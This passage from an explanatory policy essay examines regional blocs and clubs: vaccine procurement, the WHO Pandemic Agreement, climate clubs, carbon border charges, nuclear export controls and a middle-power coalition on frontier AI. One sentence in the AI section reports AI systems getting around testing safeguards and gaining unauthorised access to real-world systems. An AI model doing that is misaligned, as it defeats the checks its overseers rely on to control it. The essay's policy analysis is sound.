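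The EU's scheme had problems too. AstraZeneca delivered about 30 million doses in the first quarter of 2021, although the Commission said the company had promised 120 million. The European Court of Auditors found that the EU had started buying vaccines later than Britain and the United States. The EU caught up because it had ordered from several companies and had factories on its own territory.

The African trust had neither advantage. It pooled the demand of 55 states but signed its main contract nine months after the EU began negotiating. It also had only one supplier for most of the year. Aspen, a South African company, filled vials for Johnson & Johnson, and millions of them went to Europe while Africa was short of vaccine. In early September 2021, the African Union's envoy announced that these exports would stop and that Europe would return some of the doses.

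### How one bloc's orders can delay everyone else

Suppose a factory makes 10 million doses a month. A bloc orders 60 million in advance, and a poorer country later orders 20 million. If the factory fills orders in the sequence it receives them, the poorer country waits six months and then gets its doses over the next two. Filling the bloc's order first doesn't change how many doses the factory makes, but it means the bloc's young adults get doses before the poorer country's nurses.

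If the bloc's money pays for a second production line, the poorer country still gets its doses after the bloc but waits less. At 20 million doses a month, the factory completes the bloc's order in three months and the poorer country's in the fourth. In 2020, advance payments helped companies expand before their vaccines had approval, but also reserved much of the early output.

Export controls can make it harder for countries outside a bloc to get vaccines. From 30 January 2021, the EU required companies that had sold it vaccines in advance to get permission before exporting doses made there. In March, Italy blocked the export of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia, with the European Commission's support. Later that month, the EU told officials to also consider whether the destination country restricted its own exports and how far its vaccination campaign had progressed. The controls lapsed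 at the end of 2021.

The EU had a reasonable defence. Officials refused very few export requests, and the rule exempted COVAX deliveries and exports to the poorer countries that COVAX served. Between December 2020 and late March 2021, while short of doses itself, the EU exported 77 million, compared with the roughly 88 million its members had received. Britain and the United States exported hardly any in those months. By October 2021 the EU had exported more than a billion doses to over 150 countries. Its contracts for 4.6 billion doses included options and deliveries for later years, so they overstate what it kept from others in 2021.

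The defence works better as a comparison with Britain and the United States than as an answer to the complaint from Africa. Only about 87 million of those billion doses went to low- and middle-income countries through COVAX. Most of the rest went to countries that could pay, such as Japan and Britain. The EU's purchasing scheme did well for its members, and the EU was more open than its closest rivals, but who was vaccinated first still depended largely on wealth.

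### What Europe and Africa built afterwards

The EU began a common stockpile of medical supplies within weeks of Italy's unanswered request. In 2021 it created the Health Emergency Preparedness and Response Authority (HERA), with a planned budget of €6 billion over six years, to buy and store vaccines and other medical supplies. Manufacturers have since agreed to reserve capacity for up to 325 million vaccine doses a year for emergencies. A law of November 2022 lets the Commission recognise an EU-wide health emergency without waiting for WHO, a power similar to one Africa CDC had just received.

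HERA was also the EU agency behind Africa's mpox deal, so an institution that a bloc builds for its own members can help outsiders, as long as the bloc has enough supplies for itself. Europe had few mpox cases in 2024 and could easily spare the doses. A disease spreading quickly on both continents would be a harder test.

Africa has done more to build regional authority over epidemics than to build vaccine production. The African Union activated an epidemics fund in February 2025 and wants African factories to supply 60% of the continent's vaccines by 2040, up from about 1%. Evaborhene warns that until then, an African emergency declaration raises demand for vaccines whose supply depends on foreign companies and governments. Half of the mpox doses delivered in the first year were LC16, a Japanese vaccine, and nearly all the rest came from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic.

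### The unfinished Pandemic Agreement

A dispute over bird flu had already shown why sharing vaccines needs a wider agreement. In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending virus samples to WHO because foreign companies were using such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. WHO's members took until 2011 to agree on a framework, limited to influenza, under which countries share virus samples and manufacturers that use them sign contracts to supply part of any pandemic vaccine.

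In December 2021 WHO's members decided to negotiate a broader agreement. They missed their first deadline in May 2024 and adopted the text in May 2025, but left the annex on samples and benefits for later. Participating manufacturers would aim to supply WHO with 20% of their vaccines, drugs and tests as they produce them during a pandemic, donating at least half of that and selling the rest at affordable prices.

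In the factory example, a 20% share would give the poorer country 2 million doses in the first month, perhaps enough for its health workers. Both orders would still be complete by the end of the eighth month, but the bloc would get its last doses about six weeks later than it would without the share. Companies made roughly 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine by the end of 2021, so 20% from all of them would have been about 2.2 billion, more than twice what COVAX had delivered by then. The total would be smaller if some companies stayed out.

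Negotiators missed the annex's original deadline of May 2026 and extended the talks by up to a year, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reported. One dispute is over access to genetic sequences, which richer countries want to be anonymous, according to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymous access would speed up research, but WHO could not hold a company to its obligations without knowing that it had used the data.

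In September, members were also still arguing over which pathogens count as having pandemic potential and how to organise the laboratories and databases. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026), written for the advocacy group Third World Network, says that delegations saw no reason to rush, given the stakes. The ninth round ended on 13 November with progress on both access and benefits but no final text, according to Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026). Three more rounds will follow between January and March 2027.

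The agreement needs 60 ratifications to take effect and has none yet. Even if the assembly adopts the annex in May 2027, more than five years after governments decided to negotiate, the agreement is unlikely to bind anyone before 2028.

The United States will probably not be among the first to join. It says its withdrawal from WHO took effect on 22 January 2026, according to *WHO missed another deadline on its pandemic pathogen deal* (2026) by Rebel News, a Canadian outlet critical of the agreement. The manufacturers' contracts would be with WHO, so an American company could in principle sign one. But the American government could still restrict that company's exports in an emergency, and the country makes so many of the world's most advanced vaccines that others could not replace them quickly.

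WHO's members can make rules faster when the rules apply to every country that doesn't opt out. In June 2024 they amended the International Health Regulations, the existing rules on reporting outbreaks, to create a higher level of alert called a pandemic emergency. The amendments took effect in September 2025 for every country that had not rejected them or asked for more time. The United States rejected them but could not block them for other countries.

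### Where a region is enough

A region can train laboratory staff, trace contacts across shared borders, keep stockpiles and buy vaccines jointly without waiting for the rest of the world. Its members benefit even if no one else does the same. Joint buying works best if the region has money ready before a crisis and factories nearby. A region with neither gains some bargaining power by buying jointly, but can still be among the last to receive vaccines.

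Regional bodies can also issue warnings, and having more than one body with that authority is useful. WHO may lose interest in a disease once it fades in most of the world, while a regional agency may hesitate to offend a member whose trade would suffer from a warning. But both depend on national laboratories for information, so a second agency adds little if the affected country is not testing.

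Sharing samples and vaccines requires nearly every country to take part. Outbreak detection depends partly on the countries with the weakest surveillance, and no one knows where the next pandemic will start. The countries most likely to find a new virus often can't manufacture a vaccine.

Two regional blocs, such as the African Union and the EU, could strike part of the bargain themselves by exchanging samples for a guaranteed share of vaccines. Their deal would cover many likely outbreaks and a good part of the world's vaccine production. But if the next virus appeared in a Southeast Asian country, its government would have no such guarantee and might withhold its samples, as Indonesia did in 2007.

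## Does a bloc draw outsiders in or push them away?

A bloc that buys vaccines for its members has something outsiders want. It can keep that benefit to itself, or recruit other countries by offering it to any that accept its rules. But the offer can alienate countries that cannot meet the terms or that suspect the members of protecting their own industries.

### How a penalty changes the choice

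In the worked example of Barrett's participation game, a fourth country received 12 by staying out and would have received only 6 by joining. If the members also tax the outsider's exports, and the tax costs it more than 6, it does better by joining. The same is true of each remaining country, so all 100 join and nobody pays the tax.

A small club may be unable to impose such a large penalty. If each member's tax costs an outsider 0.5, three members' taxes cost it only 1.5, and the club needs at least 13 members before an outsider gains by joining. After that, each new member increases the pressure on the remaining outsiders, as happened with the Montreal Protocol's trade limits. A club that starts too small can therefore fail even if a larger one would have kept growing.

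### Nordhaus's climate club

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a club of this kind for climate change. Members would agree on a minimum price for emitting a tonne of carbon dioxide, which each could reach through a tax or tradable permits. They would also charge a uniform percentage tariff on all imports from non-members, regardless of how much pollution went into making them.

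He tested the idea in a model with 15 regions, some of them single countries such as the United States, China and India. He combined four carbon prices with 11 tariffs, from zero to 10%, and looked for coalitions that no region or group of regions would gain by changing. In one example, the other high-income countries have formed a club with a carbon price of $25, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year:

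| | No tariff | 4% tariff |
|---|---|---|
| United States joins | −1.2 | 35.5 |
| United States stays out | 7.0 | −8.6 |
| Net gain from joining | −8.2 | 44.1 |

With the tariff, the United States would lose $15.6 billion in trade by staying out. If it joined, it would gain $36.7 billion from taxing imports from the remaining outsiders. That gain disappears once every region has joined, but even a 2% tariff would then cost the United States about $10 billion a year if it left.

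Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. Nordhaus also started the model with the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, which had no such penalty, and their coalition always collapsed. With tariffs, the results depended on how much the club asked of its members:

| Carbon price per tonne | Emission cut if every region joins | Tariff needed for nearly all the possible gains |
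|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 2–3% |
| $25 | 18% | 2–3% |
| $50 | 36% | About 5% |
| $100 | 72% | Full participation not reached even at 10% |

The club fails at $100 because the cost of joining grows much faster than the penalty for staying out. Nordhaus always set the carbon price equal to the worldwide damage from a tonne of emissions. By his basic formula, quadrupling both from $25 to $100 makes the American loss from joining 16 times as large, about $131 billion instead of $8.2 billion. The 4% tariff still makes a difference of only about $52 billion. At $50 the loss would be about $33 billion, so the United States would still join.

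When most regions stay out of the club and pay the tariff, it hurts them less because few countries charge it. At moderate tariffs, a club with a target carbon price of $100 achieved a lower global average carbon price than one with a target of $50.

The model assumes each extra tonne of emissions does the same damage. Nordhaus pointed out that a catastrophic threshold could change the results, because many combinations of countries could keep emissions below it, and groups might keep joining and leaving. His findings are therefore better evidence about gradual warming than about a sudden catastrophe.

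### Objections to the climate club

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, but large ones might. When the United States raised tariffs on most of its trading partners in 2025, China and Canada retaliated with their own tariffs, while the EU and Japan negotiated. Retaliation would reduce the trade gains that make the club attractive. A country that traded mostly with a large outsider might then do better by staying out too.

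The tariff would also conflict with trade law, since members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) must generally treat each other equally. Nordhaus wanted governments to amend the law to allow the tariff and forbid retaliation. But the WTO decides by consensus, so the countries facing the tariff would have to approve the amendment, and the club would need the kind of global agreement it was meant to avoid before it could start. Nordhaus also warned that the danger to open trade might outweigh the benefits.

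Even the possibility of a legal conflict can discourage governments. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, which draws lessons for AI from older agreements, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) report that fear of breaking WTO rules has led environmental negotiators to avoid trade measures.

The largest outsiders may be the hardest to attract. Across the 40 versions with a tariff, Canada joined in 88% and the EU in 83%, but China in only 63% and India in 53%. South Africa, whose economy depends heavily on coal, joined least often, in 45%. The best carbon price also differed by region: when a tonne of emissions did $25 of damage, it was $38 for the EU, $28 for the United States and $14 for China. A club whose founders all want a high price may therefore set terms that the outsiders it most needs will refuse.

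### The EU's carbon border charge

The EU has fully applied a charge on the carbon content of some imports since 1 January 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU agrees to tighten carbon rules with new taxes on imports*. The charge covers iron and steel, cement, fertilisers, aluminium, electricity and hydrogen. It is mainly meant to prevent leakage by making foreign producers face costs similar to those of EU producers, who need permits for their emissions.

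For example, if making a tonne of steel emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide and permits cost €75 per tonne of emissions, the importer owes €150 once the charge is at full strength. If the steelmaker has already paid €20 per tonne of emissions at home, the importer owes €110. If the home carbon price rises to €75, the importer owes nothing, and the exporting country's government collects the €150 instead of the EU.

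That gives other governments a reason to price carbon, but a weak one if they sell little to the EU. If a country sends 5% of its steel there, a national carbon price also raises costs for the other 95%. Nordhaus therefore expected such charges to do little to attract members. The United States exports less than 1% of its electricity, for example, so a border charge would barely affect its coal-fired power stations.

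Governments have responded in very different ways:

| Country | Response | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Agreed to link its carbon market to the EU's | Already had a carbon price |
| Turkey | Passed a law in 2025 that provides for a carbon market | Sends about 40% of its exports to the EU, so it is unusually exposed |
| China | Extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, while criticising the charge | Had long planned to add heavy industry |
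| India | Is building a carbon market, while opposing the charge as protectionist | Also has domestic reasons for the market |
| Russia | Began a WTO dispute in 2025 | Sanctions had already cut its exports to the EU |
| United States | Pressed for concessions | Has no national carbon price |

Turkey is the best evidence that the charge can change policy. China and India show that a government can oppose a club's rule and still adapt to it. But governments have so far responded to an expected cost, since importers will not start buying certificates for 2026 imports until February 2027. The charge also starts small, because EU producers still receive many free permits, and it will not reach full strength until 2034.

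The EU made some concessions before any money was due. In 2025 it exempted importers of less than 50 tonnes a year of most covered goods and promised the United States additional flexibility. India's government said that its trade deal with the EU, concluded in January 2026, guaranteed it any flexibility that the EU gave to others. Concessions to large outsiders can prevent disputes, but each one also gives other governments reason to think that resistance may work.

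Even so, EU governments and the European Parliament provisionally agreed on 1 December 2026 to expand and strengthen the charge (Reuters, *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy*, 2026). From 2028 it would also cover 417 types of more highly processed goods, raising the value of covered imports from €111 billion to €265 billion a year, according to SteelOrbis' *EU Council and Parliament reach agreement on CBAM extension*. The deal allows temporary exemptions, but mainly to protect the EU's own market from serious harm or sustained price rises.

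Mondaq's *EU’s CBAM Downstream Extension And Anti-Circumvention Amendments* explains that the new rules also target resource shuffling, in which a producer with several plants sends its cleanest output to the EU and changes nothing else. Take a company with two steel plants, each making a million tonnes a year. One emits 0.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel and the other emits 2. If the company used to send half of each plant's output to the EU, it can send all of the cleaner plant's output instead and cut the emissions subject to the charge by 60%, while its total emissions stay the same.

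### A club that controls supply

In 1974 India tested a nuclear explosive made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The following year, seven supplier states began meeting in London to agree on export rules. They were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which had 15 members when it published its guidelines in 1978 and now has 48.

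The group tightened its rules in 1992, after inspectors discovered how much equipment Iraq had bought for a secret weapons programme. Members agreed to supply reactors and fuel only to countries that let the IAEA inspect all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear powers that the NPT recognises. They also began to control exports of goods with both nuclear and ordinary industrial uses.

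Some countries that had suffered from the restrictions later joined, including Argentina in 1994 and Brazil in 1996. But many developing countries continued to resent the group. The NPT promises its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and these countries objected that a club of exporters had added conditions they had no part in writing.

The group's exception for India in 2008 made this worse. India had never joined the NPT and had tested more weapons in 1998, but the United States wanted to trade with it and pressed the other members to allow it. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among those that resisted before agreeing. In return, India promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, open the civilian ones to inspection and continue its pause in testing. Supporters could say that more Indian reactors would come under inspection. Critics replied that India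 had received a benefit that other countries got only by giving up nuclear weapons.

Pakistan also has nuclear weapons and is outside the NPT, but it did not receive a similar exception. India and Pakistan both applied to join the group in 2016, and neither has got in. The group admits members by consensus, so if India joined first, it could block Pakistan indefinitely. China has insisted on common criteria for all applicants outside the NPT.

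A club that controls access to a market can hurt outsiders even if it includes only part of that market, because they lose some of their sales, but a club that controls supply may need almost every seller. If seven of the eight companies that make a specialised pump are in member countries, an outsider that needs 200 pumps may be able to buy them all from the eighth. Export restrictions also reduce members' sales, whereas tariffs bring them revenue, so each member of a supply club has a reason to cheat.

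A supply club can also lose its power as outsiders learn to make the product themselves. Pakistan assembled much of its enrichment programme by buying parts from European companies, and its network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Export controls can still delay outsiders, but while the controls last, members need to offer them a reason to stop trying. This is harder than in a climate club, where every new member helps, because easier access to nuclear technology could itself increase the danger.

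### Do blocs divide the world?

Several clubs at once could leave the world with competing rules. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) makes this argument about AI in its last chapter. Researchers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Cambridge led the work for the World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing. The chapter criticises access standards and rules made by "small cliques", argues that bilateral and bloc arrangements have made international rules less open and less well coordinated, and concludes that the United Nations should be at the centre of the system.

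This argument groups agreements between allies with export controls and technology blockades, but a bloc that shares its safety tests with everyone does not exclude outsiders the way a chip embargo does. The report also supports regional norms beneath a set of global rules, so it seems to object only to closed or rival blocs. China's government has its own interest in this position, because American export controls restrict its access to advanced chips.

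There is some evidence of division at the UN. In 2024 the General Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one promoted by the United States and the other by China. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) describes the groups of supporting countries that grew out of them, one of about 70 led by the United States and Morocco and one of about 80 led by China and Zambia. Membership tended to follow the divide between richer and poorer countries.

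Defenders of small groups can reply that both resolutions passed without a vote, so the rivalry did not stop states from adopting common texts, though neither text is binding. Many groups have also opened to non-members. By 2024, nine non-members had accepted the AI principles of the OECD, a body of mostly rich countries, alongside its 38 members. Natorski counts 54 states and the EU in the group supporting the AI process of the G7, a forum of seven large advanced economies.

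But a country that joins later usually accepts a text that others wrote. The Council of Europe went further with its treaty on AI and human rights, which its 46 members negotiated with ten countries from outside Europe, including the United States, Canada, Japan, Mexico, Argentina and Australia. Those countries could influence the text before it was final, but most of Africa and Asia took no part.

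When several bodies cover the same subject, governments can also choose the one whose rules suit them best, which is called forum shopping. A government that wants to look active without accepting limits can take its proposal to a body that cannot enforce anything. Cihon and colleagues describe how rich countries moved talks on intellectual property from a UN trade body to a specialised agency and then to the WTO, despite protests from developing countries. Powerful states are generally best placed to forum shop, and they can also afford to send experts to every meeting, which poorer states and campaign groups often cannot.

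Forum shopping can lead to stricter rules. When talks on landmines stalled in a UN forum that worked by consensus, willing governments negotiated a ban elsewhere, the 1997 Ottawa Treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined, but most countries did. Whether a new forum weakens or strengthens the rules depends largely on who moves the talks and why.

A single global body does not guarantee consistent rules either. Until the Kigali Amendment, the Montreal Protocol encouraged the use of HFCs, which warm the climate, while another global treaty was meant to limit climate change. Both agreements had nearly universal membership, so blocs did not cause the conflict.

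The objection that small groups lack legitimacy is most serious when they impose burdens on outsiders. Defenders of small groups answer that including everyone can slow negotiations and weaken the result. According to Cihon and colleagues, 19 countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% tariff cut. The trade talks that began in 1986 took 91 months to achieve a 38% cut among 125 parties. Negotiators also gave the Paris climate agreement few legal obligations so that the United States could join without a Senate vote, but the country later left.

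Cihon and colleagues conclude that a well-designed central body could reduce costs and prevent conflicts, but that a bad one could be worse than having many bodies, because it might block better attempts. They recommend watching whether separate bodies contradict each other, coordinate their work and fill gaps. Trade agreements took decades to come together in the WTO, somewhat like the simulated shift from local to global agreements. For AI, *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a review of a book by Maas, describes a system in which many actors have different kinds of power and no common plan.

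### Rules that let outsiders in

The clubs described here differ most in how an outsider can qualify for the benefits and what help it gets:

| | Montreal Protocol | EU carbon border charge | Nuclear Suppliers Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can qualify | Any state | Any country that joins or links to the EU's carbon market; others get credit for carbon prices paid | States that all existing members accept |
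| Are the conditions public? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but meeting them does not guarantee entry |
| Can an outsider comply without joining? | Yes | Partly, by pricing carbon | Yes, by following the export guidelines, but without a vote |
| Help with the cost | A dedicated fund | Some aid, but no guaranteed share of the revenue | None comparable |

Open membership matters most when a club penalises outsiders. The penalty gives outsiders an incentive to change their conduct only if doing so lets them escape it. Otherwise, they have reason to form a rival group. But open membership can weaken a club that decides by consensus. It works better with majority voting, or if applicants must accept rules that the founders have already agreed.

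Published criteria reduce the suspicion that members admit their friends and exclude their rivals. Britain, for example, has set out conditions for exempting a country's goods from the carbon border charge it is introducing in January 2027, according to SteelOrbis' *UK plans CBAM exemptions for EU, EEA and Switzerland from January 2027*. The country must link its carbon market to Britain's, directly or through another participant. Its market must cover the emissions from the goods, and its rebates must be no more generous than Britain's. Britain and the EU agreed on 20 November 2026 to link their markets, and the EU will exempt British goods once the link is working. A government can work towards conditions like these, but members that publish them lose some freedom to make exceptions, such as the one for India in 2008.

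Compatible standards let countries cooperate without adopting identical laws. Under the EU's carbon border charge, a country can tax carbon while the EU uses permits, and that country's exporters still receive credit for the tax they have paid. Two blocs could accept each other's safety inspections if they agreed on what inspectors must check. But mutual recognition can spread weak rules if the blocs do not verify that each other's inspections are equally strict.

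Help for late joiners is more controversial. Nordhaus left payments between countries out of his club because he feared endless bargaining. If three regions share a gain of 300 equally, two of them can outvote the third and take 110 each, leaving it 80. The third can then offer one of them a better deal, and so on. Nordhaus preferred to excuse the poorest countries until their incomes rose. The Montreal Protocol's fund limits such bargaining by paying only the agreed extra cost of switching chemicals. A country that wants to comply but cannot afford new equipment may need this help before a penalty can persuade it to join.

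## What can a coalition without the United States and China do about advanced AI?

Most developers of frontier AI are American or Chinese, but people almost everywhere use their models. Since September 2026, several dozen other governments have been looking for ways to influence these developers. Many are middle powers, which in AI usually means states other than the United States and China that have some economic or diplomatic weight. They have many customers for AI companies, but few of the computers that companies use to train frontier models.

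### The Finnish-Norwegian call

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal on 21 September 2026. The text, in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols. These should include mandatory testing before a model's release and independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks.
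2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that every region has access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluations.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

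On launch day, the page listed 22 leaders from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Kenya, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later and noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. More than 30 leaders had endorsed the call by the end of October.

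The call is not binding. It creates no agency and does not define the thresholds, as Hindustan Times (2026) pointed out. It also asks companies for "mandatory" tests, but only governments can make tests mandatory, and the signatories did not promise to pass a law requiring them.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). But the United States and the Soviet Union both helped found the IAEA in 1957, and its inspectors mainly check that states without nuclear weapons are not making them. If the United States and China refused to join an AI inspectorate, it could miss most of the places where companies train frontier models, even if it inspected most other countries.

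### From the call to Paris

Leaders from 31 countries joined an online meeting about the Finnish-Norwegian call on 28 October, according to Calea Europeană's *Dan Neculăescu* (2026). On 9 November the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought governments and AI companies together for a second declaration. Its text, in the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists the Finnish-Norwegian call among the efforts it builds on.

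The Paris meeting went further because companies made commitments too. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that developers promised to disclose their models' known risks, let qualified outside experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm, and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers. Both groups agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a common public repository.

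Seven companies took part, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The French presidency said no earlier declaration had brought together company commitments to a coordinated international response. That somewhat overstates how new the declaration was, since companies had already promised to assess and limit the risks of frontier models at a summit in Seoul in 2024. The French announcement gave no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

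The American Treasury secretary and the leaders of Britain and Japan attended. Participation therefore went well beyond the original signatories, but ABC Color names no Chinese official among the participants. Britain plans to take up the subject again when it chairs the G20, a forum of large economies, in 2027.

### How much computing power is left?

The United States and China host around 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to *Capability club*, an essay from the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank. A coalition of every other country would host only about a ninth as much capacity as those two. The United States and China also released 73 cutting-edge AI models in 2024, while all other countries together released 13.

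A coalition without the United States and China could regulate training on its own territory, but little of the training that matters happens there. A strict rule could also cause leakage, because a company could avoid it by training its model in the United States and selling access over the internet.

### Access to the market

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr suggest that countries use access to their markets as leverage over AI developers. In a Project Syndicate commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), they argue that countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members should set common safety requirements. A developer would have to test its models before release and accept independent audits to sell in any of these markets. The EU's AI Act already ties market access to safety duties, and the proposal would extend this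 approach to other countries.

Whether a developer complies depends on the size of the market and the cost of the requirement. Suppose a company makes a profit of $20 billion a year worldwide. Testing and audits would cost it $0.5 billion a year, delaying every release by three months would cost it $5 billion, and giving up its next, more capable model would cost it $15 billion. If it can only comply or leave the market, it makes these choices:

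| Who sets the rule | Profit at stake | Testing and audits | Three-month delay everywhere | No more capable model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One country with 2% of its profit | $0.4 billion | Leaves | Leaves | Leaves |
| A bloc with 20% | $4 billion | Complies | Leaves | Leaves |
| A coalition with 35% | $7 billion | Complies | Complies | Leaves |

The small country gains most from acting jointly, since it could not get even the tests by itself. But the coalition cannot make the developer stop building more capable models, because stopping would cost the company more than the whole coalition market is worth. Nordhaus's climate club had a similar limit, as it worked at moderate carbon prices but failed at $100 a tonne.

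A large bloc might be able to require tests without other countries' support. If so, those countries would add little to its bargaining power over testing, but they could contribute evaluators and make it harder for the United States to single out the bloc for retaliation.

Testing is also the requirement most likely to help people outside the coalition. If evaluators find a serious flaw before release, the developer can fix it for everyone. Other requirements may protect only the members. For example, a developer could block dangerous biology questions from users in the coalition but answer them elsewhere. A pathogen made with the unblocked version could still spread to the coalition's countries.

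Conditions on sales also do little about models that a company has not yet sold. The Finnish-Norwegian call refers to AI systems that got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems, which a model can do while its developer is still testing it. The coalition could instead require a company to follow certain practices everywhere, including in its own laboratories. But it would need to send inspectors to the United States or China to check compliance, and either government could refuse to let them in.

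### Would developers simply leave?

Developers have already withheld some products from strict markets. In 2024 Meta said it would not release in the EU its next models that could handle images as well as text, because it found the rules there too unpredictable. A coalition that demanded too much could end up with older models than its competitors. Its companies would lose business, and its governments might have weaker defences against cyberattacks.

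Other disputes have ended differently. Italy's data-protection authority restricted ChatGPT at the end of March 2023, and OpenAI withdrew it there. OpenAI restored access about four weeks later, after giving users more information about their data and adding an age check. Those changes were cheap, as tests would be in the example. Both disputes were mainly about personal data, so they are weaker evidence of how a developer would respond to a rule that delayed its most important product.

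The outcome also depends on how easily the coalition could replace what it lost. Suppose frontier AI adds 0.5%, or $125 billion a year, to the output of a coalition with a $25 trillion economy. If every developer left, the coalition would lose all of that, about 18 times the $7 billion that the company in the example stood to lose. If only one developer left and a rival's model provided 90% of the benefit, the coalition would lose $12.5 billion, and the rival would gain the customers. A coalition is therefore in a much stronger position against one company than against several acting together.

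A government could remove that advantage by withholding all its companies' models at once, and this danger is not only theoretical. *French president urges US to share cutting edge AI*, a report on the G7 summit in June 2026, said that the Trump administration had just barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest and most powerful models. Macron called the order "strictly nationalist" but welcomed the recognition that frontier models could be dangerous.

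### Machines that only a few countries make

Some middle powers also supply equipment, materials and chips that the AI industry needs. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and German companies supply the mirrors and lasers for those machines. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that goes into AI chips, and Japanese companies make many of the chemicals and much of the other equipment used in chipmaking. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures most of the most advanced chips.

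A supply club needs nearly every seller, and ASML is the only seller of its kind of machine. This looks like the coalition's strongest leverage, but it would be difficult to use. The machines contain American parts, which gives Washington a say over their export. In 2023 the Dutch and Japanese governments tightened their export rules after the United States pressed them to restrict sales to China. So far, the United States has used Dutch and Japanese suppliers to put pressure on China, but their home governments have not used them to put pressure on the United States.

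An embargo would also work slowly. Even if production of AI chips stopped completely, companies would still have the chips that trained today's models. They could use those chips to train more models, and better methods might get more out of the same hardware. Meanwhile, the coalition's own data centres would run short of chips.

The countries that hold these positions haven't formed a group. The Netherlands and Germany were on the list of signatories on 21 September, but Japan and South Korea were not.

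### Testing models together

Countries can share evaluations without threatening anyone. Britain and Norway agreed on 12 November 2026 to explore closer cooperation between Britain's AI Security Institute and AI Norway, according to the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*. The two bodies would exchange model-testing methods and knowledge about what advanced systems can do. The Paris declaration also relies on an existing international network of government testing bodies.

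Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 500 test runs. An institute that does 200 runs has a 33% chance of seeing it at least once. Five institutes that each do 200 different runs and share the results have about an 86% chance. If all five repeat the same runs, they learn little more than one would, so they need to divide the work as well as share the results.

Shared testing is especially useful to countries that couldn't afford their own institute. Kenya, for example, could use a British or Singaporean evaluation to decide whether to allow a model on government computers. It would have to trust the evaluators, which is one reason to include experts from several regions.

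The institutes still need access to the models. Developers have usually given it voluntarily, and the Paris declaration continues that approach. Making access a condition of selling in the coalition's markets would be more reliable, because a company that refused could lose customers. Without that condition, an institute can warn the public about a model it has tested, but it cannot test one that the developer withholds.

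### Building a frontier model together

ECFR proposes a club with a different purpose, in which the EU and countries such as Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea would develop advanced AI together so that they depend less on the United States and China. Members would run joint research programmes and give each other access to their computing centres in exchange for a financial contribution. They would also offer the results to poorer countries that now have to choose between American and Chinese systems.

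The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and researchers at several universities made a similar proposal in November 2025. According to the Paris Peace Forum (2025), they warned that countries unable to develop their own models would have to choose between "dependence and weakness".

Catching up would be expensive. The EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven planned large AI computing centres, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said that what she calls tech sovereignty would need at least €500 billion. ECFR accepts that matching the superpowers is probably too expensive for any one of these countries, and hopes that new methods will make frontier AI cheaper. France and Germany have backed a search for such methods, but nobody knows whether it will succeed.

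A joint model could increase the danger it was meant to help members manage. In the earlier example of five laboratories, adding a sixth that is equally careful would raise the yearly chance of an accident from 4.9% to 5.9%. Another serious competitor might also lead existing developers to spend less time testing.

There are still two safety arguments for some joint capacity. The coalition could use its computers to develop safety methods and share them with every developer. It could also develop a model good enough for hospitals and public services to fall back on if foreign models were withdrawn. Even if that model were not the best in the world, it would make a threat of withdrawal less frightening. Both projects would cost much less than winning a race to build the most advanced AI.

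### Can neighbours do more?

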